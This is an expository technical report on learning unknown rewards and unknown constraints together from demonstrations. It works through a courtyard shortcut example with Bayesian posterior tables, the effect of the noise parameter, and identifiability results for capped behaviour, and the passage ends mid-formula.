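# Inferring unknown rewards and unknown constraints together from demonstrations

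## Rewards, constraints and demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a program, the *learner*, observes a person or agent, the *demonstrator*, carrying out a task and infers from the behaviour what the task requires. Researchers usually assume that the demonstrator pursues a reward, which represents what the demonstrator wants, within constraints, which represent what the demonstrator cannot or may not do. Most methods either take the reward as given and infer the constraints, or leave out constraints and infer the reward.

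Inferring rewards and constraints together is harder than inferring either alone, because a ban and a dislike can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a neighbour walks home from the station every evening and always goes around the park, although the path through it is shorter. The gate may be locked after dark, or it may be open and she dislikes dark parks. The two explanations account for her route about equally well, which is known as the *constraint-versus-preference ambiguity*. Her route in heavy rain could help distinguish them, because she would still have to go around if the gate were locked, but might cut through if she only mildly disliked the park.

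### Tasks, rewards and limits

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task made up of a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, probabilities for which state follows each action, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the neighbour, the states are street corners, the actions are directions to walk in, and the reward might be minus one for every minute on foot. A complete walk from station to front door is a *trajectory*, written ξ. Its total reward R(ξ) is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

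Usually the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes walked, hills climbed or unlit stretches. The weights are the *reward parameters*, written θ, and they fix how much the demonstrator values or dislikes each feature:

R_θ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) lists the features of taking action a in state s. The *nominal reward* is the part that the learner takes as known beforehand. With the neighbour, that could be the dislike of long walks, while her feelings about dark parks stay open.

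A *hard constraint*, written c, is a ban on certain states or actions that the demonstrator never breaks. The locked gate is an example. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another example from driving. A generic model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². But on one road the legal limit is 100 km/h, and one car's engine can accelerate it at no more than 4 m/s². Both limits are constraints, although one is legal and the other physical, because no trajectory of that car on that road will exceed either.

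Some limits are looser. A *cost budget* caps the average or total amount of some cost and bans nothing outright. If a doctor tells the neighbour to keep to thirty minutes of walking a day on average, a long Sunday walk is fine as long as the weekdays are short. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a bound on an expected discounted sum:

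E[ Σ γᵗ cost(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Setting ε to the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, turns the budget into a hard constraint. A constraint is *active* when the demonstrator meets it with equality, so it may be holding the demonstrator back. For example, someone who averages exactly thirty minutes of walking might well walk more without the doctor's advice, but if they average ten, we can't tell from their walking that the advice exists.

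### Two inverse problems

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward. According to Scobee and Sastry, Rudolf Kalman posed the first version of the problem for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended it to Markov decision processes in 2000. Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Every method therefore needs some further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

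*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers a constraint that the demonstrator satisfies while maximising a known reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward in an unconstrained setting. In the usual procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the learner computes the best behaviour under its current constraints and compares it with the demonstrations. If the computed path crosses a region that the demonstrator avoids, the learner marks that region as forbidden and computes again, repeating this until its behaviour matches the demonstrations.

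Liu and colleagues explain that they simplify the problem by assuming a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Fixing the reward brings the constraint closer to being *identifiable*, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data of the given kind, but does not make it fully so. For example, if a demonstrator detours around the middle of a room, a ban on the middle explains the detour. Further bans along the far walls, where the demonstrator had no reason to go, would barely change the behaviour, so the demonstrations can hardly rule them out.

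### A likelihood for imperfect choices

To weigh one explanation against another, the learner needs to know how probable the observed behaviour would be under each. Assuming a perfect demonstrator is too brittle, because a single wrong turn would refute every sensible reward. Most of the work on this problem uses a softer rule from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where better trajectories are exponentially more probable. With a constraint included, the rule reads

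p(ξ | θ, c) = exp(β R_θ(ξ)) / Z(θ, c) if c permits ξ, and 0 otherwise.

Z(θ, c) is the sum of exp(β R_θ(ξ)) over every trajectory that c permits, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The *noise parameter* β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 all permitted trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. At β = 1, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable, and five extra units about 150 times. The formula is exact only when every action has a deterministic outcome. When outcomes are random it is an approximation, and other versions of the rule exist for that case.

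Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around. For a hypothesis h and demonstrations D,

p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / p(D)

The prior p(h) is the learner's belief before seeing the data D, p(D | h) is the likelihood, and the posterior p(h | D) is the updated belief. When h is a reward function, this is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal of this approach as a full posterior distribution over reward functions, which gives more information than a single best guess.

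### Why an untaken path is evidence of a ban

Scobee and Sastry apply this method to constraints. They assume that the learner knows the reward and has a model of the environment that may lack some of the real constraints. They also give every candidate constraint the same prior probability, so the most probable constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood of a constraint c is the product of the N terms exp(β R(ξ)), divided by Z(c) raised to the power N. If c forbids any of the demonstrations, its likelihood is zero. If c permits them all, the numerator doesn't depend on c, because the reward is known and the demonstrations are fixed, so the likelihood rises as Z(c) falls. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from the sum Z(c), and trajectories with higher reward have larger terms. The maximum-likelihood constraint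 therefore permits every demonstration and forbids as much as possible of what the demonstrator would probably have done without it.

A demonstrator's avoidance of a place is strong evidence of a ban if the demonstrator had good reason to go there, and very weak evidence otherwise. Let q be the probability, in the model without the ban, that a trajectory would break it. Adding the ban multiplies the likelihood of N compliant demonstrations by (1 − q)⁻ᴺ. Ten demonstrations give a factor of 1,024 for a tempting shortcut with q = 0.5, but only about 1.1 for an out-of-the-way corner with q = 0.01.

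The factor is never below one, so any constraint that the demonstrations satisfy raises the likelihood at least a little, and an unrestricted search would forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time (a single state, action or feature). At each step they choose the constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and they stop when the fit to the demonstrations improves by less than a set threshold. They prove that after any number of additions, this greedy method has removed at least about 63% of the probability that the best set of constraints of that size could have removed.

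In their simulated test, which used a 9-by-9 grid and 100 demonstrations, every constraint the method found was real. However, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway. In their second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three free ones.

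The second test also shows one way to obtain a "known" reward. Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing the same floor with no obstacle and fitted a reward to those walks before looking for constraints. If people had already disliked the middle of the room, the earlier walks would have shown it. This is a good reason to trust the reward, but a learner with a single set of demonstrations doesn't have it. In both tests, the method outputs a single estimated set of constraints, without probabilities. It also requires that no demonstration breaks the constraint, so one walk that did could keep the method from finding it.

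### When the reward is partly unknown

Everything in that argument leans on q, and q depends on the reward. If the neighbour cares only about minutes, the path through the park is tempting, and her never taking it is strong evidence of a locked gate. If she hates dark parks, she would hardly ever have taken it, and its absence from her walks says little about the gate. A learner that is unsure of θ cannot settle c first and come back to θ afterwards. It needs a *joint posterior*, one probability distribution over reward parameters and constraints together:

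p(θ, c | D) ∝ p(D | θ, c) p(θ) p(c)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the omitted constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing the prior as p(θ) p(c) assumes that θ and c are independent before the learner sees the data, so at that stage learning about the gate would not change the learner's beliefs about the neighbour's tastes. This is often reasonable, since the neighbour's tastes do not affect whether the gate is locked.

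θ and c are still generally dependent in the posterior, because the likelihood p(D | θ, c) does not usually split into one factor containing only θ and another containing only c. The numerator does split this way, because the rewards of the observed trajectories involve θ and whether those trajectories are allowed involves c. The normalising sum Z(θ, c) usually does not, because c determines which trajectories are included and θ determines how much each one weighs. It does split in special cases, such as when a ban removes the same share of the sum for every θ. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same structure with both quantities unknown and a normalising sum that depends on both. They compute best estimates rather than the joint posterior.

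A locked gate and a dislike are both possible explanations for the same walks. If the learner finds out that the gate was open, the dislike becomes much more probable. If the learner finds out that it was locked, the walks no longer count as evidence of a dislike, and belief in the dislike falls back towards its initial level.

A *marginal posterior*, the distribution over one quantity after averaging over the other, does not preserve this connection. A learner could assign a 50% chance to a locked gate and a 50% chance to a strong dislike. These marginals are the same whether it is nearly certain that exactly one of the two holds or there is a one-in-four chance that neither does, so only the joint posterior distinguishes the cases.

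The distinction between a ban and a penalty matters when the learner reuses what it has inferred in a different task or environment, which is called *transfer*. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the second shortest avoids the state and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the second path, giving up a reward of 1 before counting any dislike of the state. This amount is called the *stake*. A ban on the state fits these demonstrations perfectly, and so does a penalty slightly larger than the stake, say 1 + η for some small positive η. In a new environment, the path through the state still earns 10 before any penalty, but the detour earns only 9 − 2η. Under the ban, the detour is still the best choice. Under the penalty, the path through the state is worth 9 − η, which is more than the detour, so a robot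 that had learned the penalty would go through the state, which is dangerous if the state is a hazard.

### How common the known-reward assumption is

Most work in the field still treats the reward as known. In a 2025 survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Liu and colleagues call the simultaneous inference of rewards and constraints "relatively unexplored". Only three of the 18 rows in the survey's summary table of key algorithms belong to the chapter on inferring both.

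Work from 2026 has mostly kept the assumption that the rewards are known. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) let the learner observe the rewards but not the costs, and aim to learn a safe policy without recovering the constraints. Shah and colleagues object that the reward is usually unknown outside the laboratory. For example, drivers share speed limits and lane boundaries, but some want the quickest route and others the prettiest.

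Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, say that assuming a known reward is standard in their branch of the field, but they also test a slightly inaccurate one. They replaced the exact reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, used the network to learn constraints for simulated robots, and counted how often the resulting behaviour broke the true constraints. On a four-legged robot with a limit on joint speeds, violations averaged 15.3 with the exact reward and 89.4 with the network. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its values reduced the average to 67.0. The effect varied by task. When a running robot had to stay on one side of a line, the slope-matched network did about as well as the exact reward (51.1 against 54.3). The test was mild because the network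 learned from true reward values, which a learner that sees only behaviour does not have.

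## Worked example: a shortcut that is never taken

A courtyard has a patch of grass in the middle. A demonstrator walks from one door to another, and crossing the grass would save two steps. The learner watches five trips, and the demonstrator goes around the grass every time. There may be a rule against walking on the grass, the demonstrator may dislike walking on it, or both. Each unknown has only a few possible values in this example, so the full joint posterior fits in a small table, and readers can check every number with a calculator.

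Each step reduces the reward by 1, so the stake is d = 2. The dislike θ is also measured in steps, so someone with θ = 3 finds crossing the grass as unpleasant as walking three extra steps. A positive θ means dislike here, so it is subtracted from the reward. θ can be 0, 3 or 6, and the patch can be banned (c = 1) or open (c = 0). The learner gives each of the six combinations a prior probability of 1/6.

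If the patch is open, crossing earns d − θ more than the detour. With only two routes and β = 1, the exponential choice rule reduces to

P(cross | θ, c = 0) = σ(d − θ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. Under a ban, the crossing drops out of the sum and every trip is a detour.

### Six hypotheses after five detours

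On an open patch, the probability of a single detour is 0.119 for a demonstrator with no dislike, 0.731 for θ = 3 and 0.982 for θ = 6. If the five trips are independent choices, the probability of five detours is the fifth power of each: 0.000024, 0.209 and 0.913. Under a ban, it is 1 for every θ. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of each of the six combinations is its likelihood divided by the sum of all six, 4.122.

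| | θ = 0 | θ = 3 | θ = 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (c = 0) | 0.000006 | 0.0507 | 0.2215 | 0.2722 |
| Banned (c = 1) | 0.2426 | 0.2426 | 0.2426 | 0.7278 |
| Total | 0.2426 | 0.2933 | 0.4641 | 1 |

The probability of a ban rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The gain is modest because an open patch with a strong dislike (θ = 6) predicts the five detours almost as well as a ban does, with a likelihood of 0.913 compared with 1. A maximum-likelihood method would report a ban, since the three banned cells tie for the highest likelihood, but its result would not show that this alternative was nearly as likely to produce the detours.

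If the learner had known that θ was 0, it would have assigned the ban a probability of 0.99998 after the same five detours. Methods with a known reward assume this kind of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use a learned model of how the system moves to generate trajectories that are near the demonstrated ones but would have earned more reward, and treat them as examples of forbidden behaviour. Crossing the courtyard is such a trajectory if θ = 0, because it earns two more than the detour. If θ = 3, crossing earns one less, so the reward alone explains why the demonstrator took the detour.

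The two rows of the table also give different estimates of the person's taste. In the banned row, the three values of θ are still equally likely, because someone who has to go around reveals nothing about whether they would have liked to cross. The mean dislike there is 3.0, as it was at the start. In the open row, the detours must come from taste or chance, and the mean is 5.4. If the learner found out that the patch was open, the probability of θ = 6 would rise from 0.46 to 0.81, whereas finding out that it was banned would bring that probability back down to one third.

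The correlation between c and θ puts a single number on this dependence. Their covariance is the probability of a ban, times the probability of no ban, times the difference between the two means:

0.728 × 0.272 × (3.00 − 5.44) = −0.48

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations (0.445 for c and 2.43 for θ) gives a correlation of about −0.45, down from zero before the first trip. The negative sign means that the more probability the learner assigns to a ban, the less dislike it needs to explain the detours.

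### How the marginals mislead a planner

The totals in the table's margins are the two marginal posteriors. If a learner stored only those and multiplied them to get joint probabilities, it would assign the combination of an open patch and no dislike a probability of 0.272 × 0.243, or about 0.066. The detours had all but ruled out that combination, and its true probability is 0.000006, so the product is too large by a factor of about 11,000. The error also affects predictions. The probability that the demonstrator crosses on the next trip is 8% under the product and 1.8% under the joint posterior.

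Suppose a robot plans a route for the demonstrator, and crossing the same patch saves five steps from the robot's starting point. If the patch is open, crossing is worth 5 − θ. Using the marginal mean of θ, 3.66, crossing is worth about +1.3. Using the mean conditional on no ban, 5.44, it is worth about −0.4. The two means give values of opposite sign for any new shortcut that saves between 3.7 and 5.4 steps.

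The conditional mean is the right one here, because the value of crossing only matters if the patch is open. If it is open, the demonstrator probably dislikes the grass a lot. Nearly three quarters of the weight behind the marginal mean comes from the banned row, where crossing is ruled out whether or not the demonstrator likes the grass.

The robot can make this mistake without ever finding out whether there is a ban. Suppose that trying the grass and being turned back adds K steps. Under the joint posterior, the expected gain from trying is 0.272 × (−0.44) − 0.728K, which is negative even when K is zero. Multiplying the marginals together instead gives 0.272 × 1.34 − 0.728K, which is positive when K is below about half a step. A robot using the product would therefore wrongly try the grass whenever K is that small.

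The marginal mean of 3.66 is correct if the robot faces a different lawn whose rules are unrelated to the first one's. Learning that the new lawn is open then gives no evidence about whether the first one was, so the robot can use the marginal mean and is right to cross.

When the reward is unknown but there are no unknown bans, a planner can safely use the mean reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), for example, judges an inferred reward by how well an agent does when it optimises the posterior mean. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a path's expected reward equals its reward under the mean weights, so averaging the weights before planning loses nothing. This no longer holds when a ban is unknown, because the ban determines which paths are available and is correlated with the weights.

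### More detours at the same stake

Observing more trips raises the probability of a ban slowly. It is 0.77 after 10 detours, 0.81 after 20 and 0.88 after 50, and it takes 102 detours to reach 0.95. The first few detours rule out θ = 0, and the next dozen or so nearly rule out θ = 3. The main remaining alternative to a ban is then an open patch with θ = 6, and each further detour lowers its likelihood by only 2%.

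A single crossing would show that there is no ban, since a hard constraint permits no exceptions. But someone with θ = 6 crosses on fewer than 2% of trips, so the learner would wait 56 trips on average to see a crossing. It would do better to watch trips with a higher stake or, as Shah and colleagues do, to watch people with different tastes avoid the same patch.

Even the slow progress above assumes that every trip is a fresh decision, which is a strong assumption about people walking to work. If the demonstrator chose the route once and has followed it out of habit since, five detours provide no more evidence than one, and the probability of a ban is only 0.62. Habit weakens the evidence more when θ is known to be 0, where the probability of a ban is 0.89 instead of 0.99998.

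Other departures from the choice rule can mislead the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner that knows how a simulated person is irrational with one that always assumes the exponential rule. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they can foresee. In the courtyard, a demonstrator who never worked out that crossing the grass was quicker would also take five detours, but not because of a ban or a dislike of the grass.

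### What the noise parameter does

So far β has been 1. In general, the probability of a detour on an open patch is σ(β(θ − d)), and the learner's conclusion depends heavily on the value it assumes for β. The same detours give these probabilities of a ban:

| β | After 5 detours | After 100 detours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.97 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
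| 2 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| No noise | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Detours are weaker evidence of a ban when the demonstrator is more reliable. A demonstrator who chose at random (β = 0) would cross an open patch on half of all trips, so five detours in a row would be unlikely without a ban. Those detours would reveal nothing about taste, though, because the choices wouldn't depend on θ. A more reliable demonstrator's choices reveal more about taste, but one who prefers the detour would almost never cross the patch even if it were open.

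In the bottom row the demonstrator always takes the better route. Any dislike greater than d then produces a detour every time, exactly as a ban does. The five detours eliminate an open patch with θ = 0, leave the other five cells equally likely, and give the ban three fifths. Further trips change nothing. More generally, suppose that a ban starts at even odds and that a share w of the prior on θ belongs to dislikes that always produce the detour. The probability of a ban then climbs to

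1 / (1 + w)

and no further. Here w is 2/3, which gives 0.6. Ghosal and colleagues prove the matching result for rewards alone: as β grows without limit, the posterior becomes the prior restricted to the rewards under which the observed choice was best (when no other choice ties with it).

Only the demonstrator's mistakes, or what look like mistakes, can therefore distinguish a ban from a strong dislike. Methods based on the exponential rule assume that such mistakes happen. Liu and colleagues describe this assumption as bounded rationality, meaning that people settle for good enough choices, so every permitted action has some chance of being taken, however poor it is. An action's long absence from the demonstrations can then count as evidence of a ban, but that evidence is only as trustworthy as the value of β.

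Researchers often fix the value of β in advance. Scobee and Sastry introduce β but then omit it from their formulas, on the grounds that a suitable reward function already captures its role. This is harmless when the reward is known and correctly scaled, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. When θ is unknown, the learner must also infer the scale. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on learning a reward from people's comparisons of AI outputs, still describes a single fixed β as the standard approach, and proposes varying it with the likely reliability of each judgement.

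Ghosal and colleagues tested how much a wrong value of β harms inference when only the reward is unknown. In simulated grid worlds, they compared a default of β = 1 with the true value and with a value fitted to the person's behaviour on rewards the learner already knew. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the fitted value did much better than the default and about as well as the true one. Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it, because the learner then gives too much weight to the person's mistakes. They advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

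That advice doesn't apply to bans. If the patch is open and the demonstrator has θ = 6 and β = 2, they will take 100 detours in a row with probability 0.97. A learner that assumed β = 0.5 would then be almost certain of a ban that doesn't exist, when the correct probability is 0.76. An overestimate causes the kind of trouble Ghosal and colleagues describe. If five detours are followed by one crossing, a learner with β = 1 rules out the ban and gives θ = 6 a probability of 23%. With β = 5, it would put that probability below one in a million because of the single crossing.

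Their remedy, calibrating β separately, is easy to apply in the courtyard. The learner could watch the same person choose between two paved routes that differ by two steps, where neither grass nor rules affect the choice. Someone who takes the shorter route 88% of the time has a β of about 1.

Without such a test, the learner can treat β as a third unknown. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) did this for preferences and noise, without unknown bans. They simulated people steering a robot across maps with zones to avoid, and computed a joint posterior over up to 20 sets of preferences and six noise levels. Fixing either the preferences or the noise at a wrong value made their estimates of the other worse. Even when they estimated both together, they could not tell the two noisiest levels apart after 20 trips, although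 40 trips helped.

If β is also unknown, with 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely, the probability of a ban stays at 0.73. But if the patch is open, the probability that β = 2 rises from 0.33 to 0.47, because a reliable demonstrator who dislikes the patch is more likely to take five detours in a row than an erratic one. If the patch is banned, the detours give no information about β or θ.

### Adding a very strong dislike

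The prior so far arbitrarily stopped at θ = 6. Suppose the learner also allows for θ = 20, which describes someone who would walk up to twenty extra steps to avoid the grass. There are now eight combinations, each with a prior probability of 1/8, and β is 1 again. The combination of θ = 20 and no ban gives the five detours a probability close to 1, so the probability of a ban falls from 0.73 to 0.65.

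The difference is larger in the long run. After 100 detours the ban has a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.95 before, and in practice it never passes 0.80. This is the formula above with w = 1/4. Each detour slightly lowers the likelihood of an open patch with θ = 20, but halving it would take more than 45 million detours. As θ grows without limit, this decrease vanishes, and an unbounded dislike behaves exactly like a ban at every finite stake.

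The same relation between penalties and constraints appears when a designer wants to limit what an agent does. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty typically matches a constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, while a finite weight can be enough for certain penalties with a kink. In practice, people often use a large finite weight instead of an infinite one. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) treats every constraint as a penalty and sets that penalty to 50 in all its experiments. If a demonstrator disliked the grass by 50 in courtyard units, we would never see them cross it to save two steps.

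The planner's answer changes as well. The mean dislike is now 7.25 if the patch is banned and 12.3 if it is open, with a marginal mean of 9.0. The five-step shortcut now has a negative value under both the marginal mean (−4.0) and the mean conditional on the patch being open (−7.3). The two means now give different signs for larger shortcuts, such as one worth ten steps, which appears to gain 1.0 under the marginal mean but actually loses 2.3 under the conditional mean.

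A dislike of 20 stops working as a ban once the stake exceeds 20 steps, just as the penalty of 1 + η in the example from Liu and colleagues fails once the stake is large enough. Folding the constraint into the reward has this weakness, but Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it requires fewer samples than inferring the constraint itself.

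At a stake of two steps, the prior limits how sure the learner can become. If very strong dislikes get 1% of the prior on θ, the probability of a ban can reach 0.99, but if they get a quarter, it can reach only 0.80. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes a similar need for a prior, although its own method assumes a known reward. To learn rewards and constraints together, a learner would need some way to specify which combinations of the two it prefers.

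## What unlimited demonstrations can and cannot reveal

The learner in the courtyard was still partly unsure after many more trips. To see how much uncertainty would always remain, suppose the learner has watched for so long that it knows exactly how often the demonstrator makes each choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study this limit in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for demonstrators who keep to cost budgets. They assume the learner knows the budgets and must infer only the reward. Even then, many rewards can fit the demonstrations equally well.

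### A cap on crossings

Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. In the courtyard, these are the rewards of the detour and the crossing for someone who doesn't mind the grass, since crossing saves two steps. The demonstrator may take the second action at most three quarters of the time, a cap that a groundskeeper might set instead of a ban to let the grass recover.

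With β = 1 and no cap, this demonstrator would cross on σ(2), or 88%, of trips. The cap lowers this to exactly 75%. A learner that doesn't know about the cap would invert the choice rule and infer a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10, when the true gap is 2. It would attribute the difference to a dislike of the grass equivalent to 0.9 steps.

The missing 0.9 is the cap's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the demonstrator's objective would increase if the groundskeeper loosened the cap. The objective is the expected reward plus a bonus for varied choices, because maximising that sum produces the exponential choice rule. Raising the cap from 75% to 76% would increase the objective by about 0.009 per trip. A constraint that isn't active has a multiplier of zero, since loosening it changes nothing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the multiplier as ξ, but this report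 uses λ to avoid a clash with the symbol for a trajectory.

Even a learner that knows about the cap can't recover the true gap. Without the cap, anyone with a gap above 1.10 would cross on more than 75% of trips. The cap holds all of them at 75%, so the learner can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10.

### When the cap is unknown too

The example extends easily to a learner that knows neither the gap g nor the cap b. The demonstrator crosses as often as they like or as often as the cap permits, whichever is less:

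crossing frequency = min(σ(g), b)

Unlimited demonstrations reveal only this minimum. If it is 0.75, then either the gap g is 1.10 and the cap b is anywhere from 0.75 to 1, or b is 0.75 and g is at least 1.10. On a chart with g on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, these pairs form an L with its corner at (1.10, 0.75). On the vertical arm, the cap is too loose to matter, so the frequency reflects taste. The true pair, (2, 0.75), is on the horizontal arm, where the cap is active and the frequency equals it.

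As trips accumulate, the posterior gathers around the L, but the data never favour one part of the L over another because every point on it predicts the same frequency. The prior alone decides how the probability spreads along it. If the priors on g and b are independent, with densities p_g and p_b, the odds that the cap is active approach

[ p_b(3/4) · P(g > log 3) ] / [ (16/3) · p_g(log 3) · P(b > 3/4) ]

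The numerator is the prior weight near the flat arm, and the denominator is the prior weight near the upright arm. The factor 16/3 appears because a small range of frequencies around 3/4 corresponds to a wider range of gaps than of caps. For example, a frequency range 0.02 wide corresponds to a cap range 0.02 wide and a gap range about 0.107 wide.

Three learners with different priors would draw these conclusions from the same unlimited data:

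| Prior on the gap | Prior on the cap | Probability that the cap is active | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 4 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.87 | 5.0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 4 | 90% no cap, otherwise uniform | 0.06 | 1.2 |

The first learner's mean happens to be close to the true gap of 2, but only because its prior stopped at 4.

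Statisticians call problems like this *partially identified*. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) reviews the standard result, which goes back to Poirier (1998). With enough data, the posterior narrows for the quantities that the data determine. Given those quantities, everything else keeps its prior distribution. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) suggests that a researcher without a prior they trust can report the set of values that fit the data, with a margin for sampling error. In the courtyard, that would mean reporting the L.

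On the L, the gap g and the cap remain dependent on each other, though knowing one doesn't always determine the other. If the learner discovers that the cap is 0.9, the gap must be 1.10, and if it discovers that the gap is 2, the cap must be 0.75. But if it discovers that the cap is 0.75, it learns only that the gap is at least 1.10, so its belief about g is the prior restricted to those values.

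The limit is different for a ban, which corresponds to b = 0. If the demonstrator never crosses in unlimited trips, the upright arm disappears, because no finite gap makes the probability of crossing exactly zero. The learner can then be certain of the ban, provided that its prior excludes an infinite dislike, but it has learned nothing about taste, as in the banned row of the five-detour table.

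### The same argument for longer tasks

Most tasks have many states, so a single crossing frequency can't describe the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the *occupancy measure*, which records the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends taking each action in each state:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to one. In the courtyard example, μ is the pair of frequencies (1/4, 3/4). Having unlimited demonstrations means knowing the demonstrator's occupancy measure, μᴱ, exactly.

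The occupancy measure μ is convenient because expected rewards and expected costs are both weighted sums of its entries. If r lists the reward of every state-action pair, the expected reward is r · μ. If Ψ lists the costs, a budget is the condition Ψ · μ ≤ b. The demonstrator picks the μ that maximises r · μ − f(μ) within the budgets, where f penalises predictable behaviour. Setting f to negative entropy, weighted by 1/β, gives the exponential choice rule at each step.

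For any such task, they prove that a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained problem with a different reward:

best behaviour for r within the budgets = best behaviour for r − Ψλ without budgets

λ contains one multiplier per budget, and each unit of an active budget's cost lowers the reward by that budget's multiplier. In the courtyard, r − Ψλ is (0, 2 − 0.9), which is the gap of 1.10 that the learner found when it ignored the cap. The demonstrator behaves exactly the same whether a rule limits the cost or they dislike each unit of it by that amount. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) covers the opposite case, in which a constraint requires a minimum amount of something useful and the multiplier adds to the reward. Several practical methods learn the merged reward r − Ψλ and split it afterwards.

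The equivalence has two conditions. One, Slater's condition, requires some behaviour to stay strictly below every budget, which rules out a ban written as a budget of zero. As the cap approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit. With a true gap of 2, it is 6.6 for a cap of 1% and 11.2 for a cap of 0.01%. Very strong dislikes in the courtyard likewise behaved more and more like a ban as they grew.

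The other condition, that f is strictly convex, fails when the demonstrator has no noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with rewards of 0 and 1 and the same cap of 3/4. A perfect optimiser takes the second action three quarters of the time. The multiplier is 1, so the merged reward is (0, 0). Every behaviour is optimal for that reward, including taking the second action every time, which breaks the cap.

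*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a merged reward always works. Some constrained problems can be solved only by choosing actions at random, whereas every ordinary Markov decision process has a best policy without randomness. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a monitoring task with the same difficulty, where the only weights that make the correct policy optimal also make every other policy optimal.

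This failure is useful to a learner because a perfect optimiser with no cap would cross on every trip or on none, unless the two routes were exactly equal in value. Someone who reliably picks the better option but crosses on 75% of trips is therefore probably under a cap. For the first prior in the table, raising β from 1 to 5 raises the probability of an active cap from 0.69 to 0.93, whereas greater reliability weakened the evidence for a ban.

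### Which rewards fit

In tasks with more than one state, a further ambiguity exists even without constraints. Give every state s a number h(s), and change the reward to

r(s, a) + h(s) − γ E[h(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. This change is known as *potential shaping*, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Andrew Ng and colleagues (1999) with showing that it never affects which behaviour is best. The amount that an agent collects in a state is exactly what it paid, after discounting, to get there. Over a whole trajectory, the payments cancel and only h at the starting state remains, which is the same for every choice the agent could make.

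For example, if γ = 0.9 and h is 10 at the bakery corner and 0 everywhere else, the reward for walking to the corner falls by 9, and the reward for whatever the neighbour does there rises by 10. That rise is worth 9 one step earlier, so the two changes cancel. Her best route home stays the same, and no amount of watching her would reveal whether the reward includes this term.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem describes every reward that fits. Under the exponential choice rule, these are the rewards of the form

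r = ∇f(μᴱ) + shaping + Σ λᵢ Ψᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

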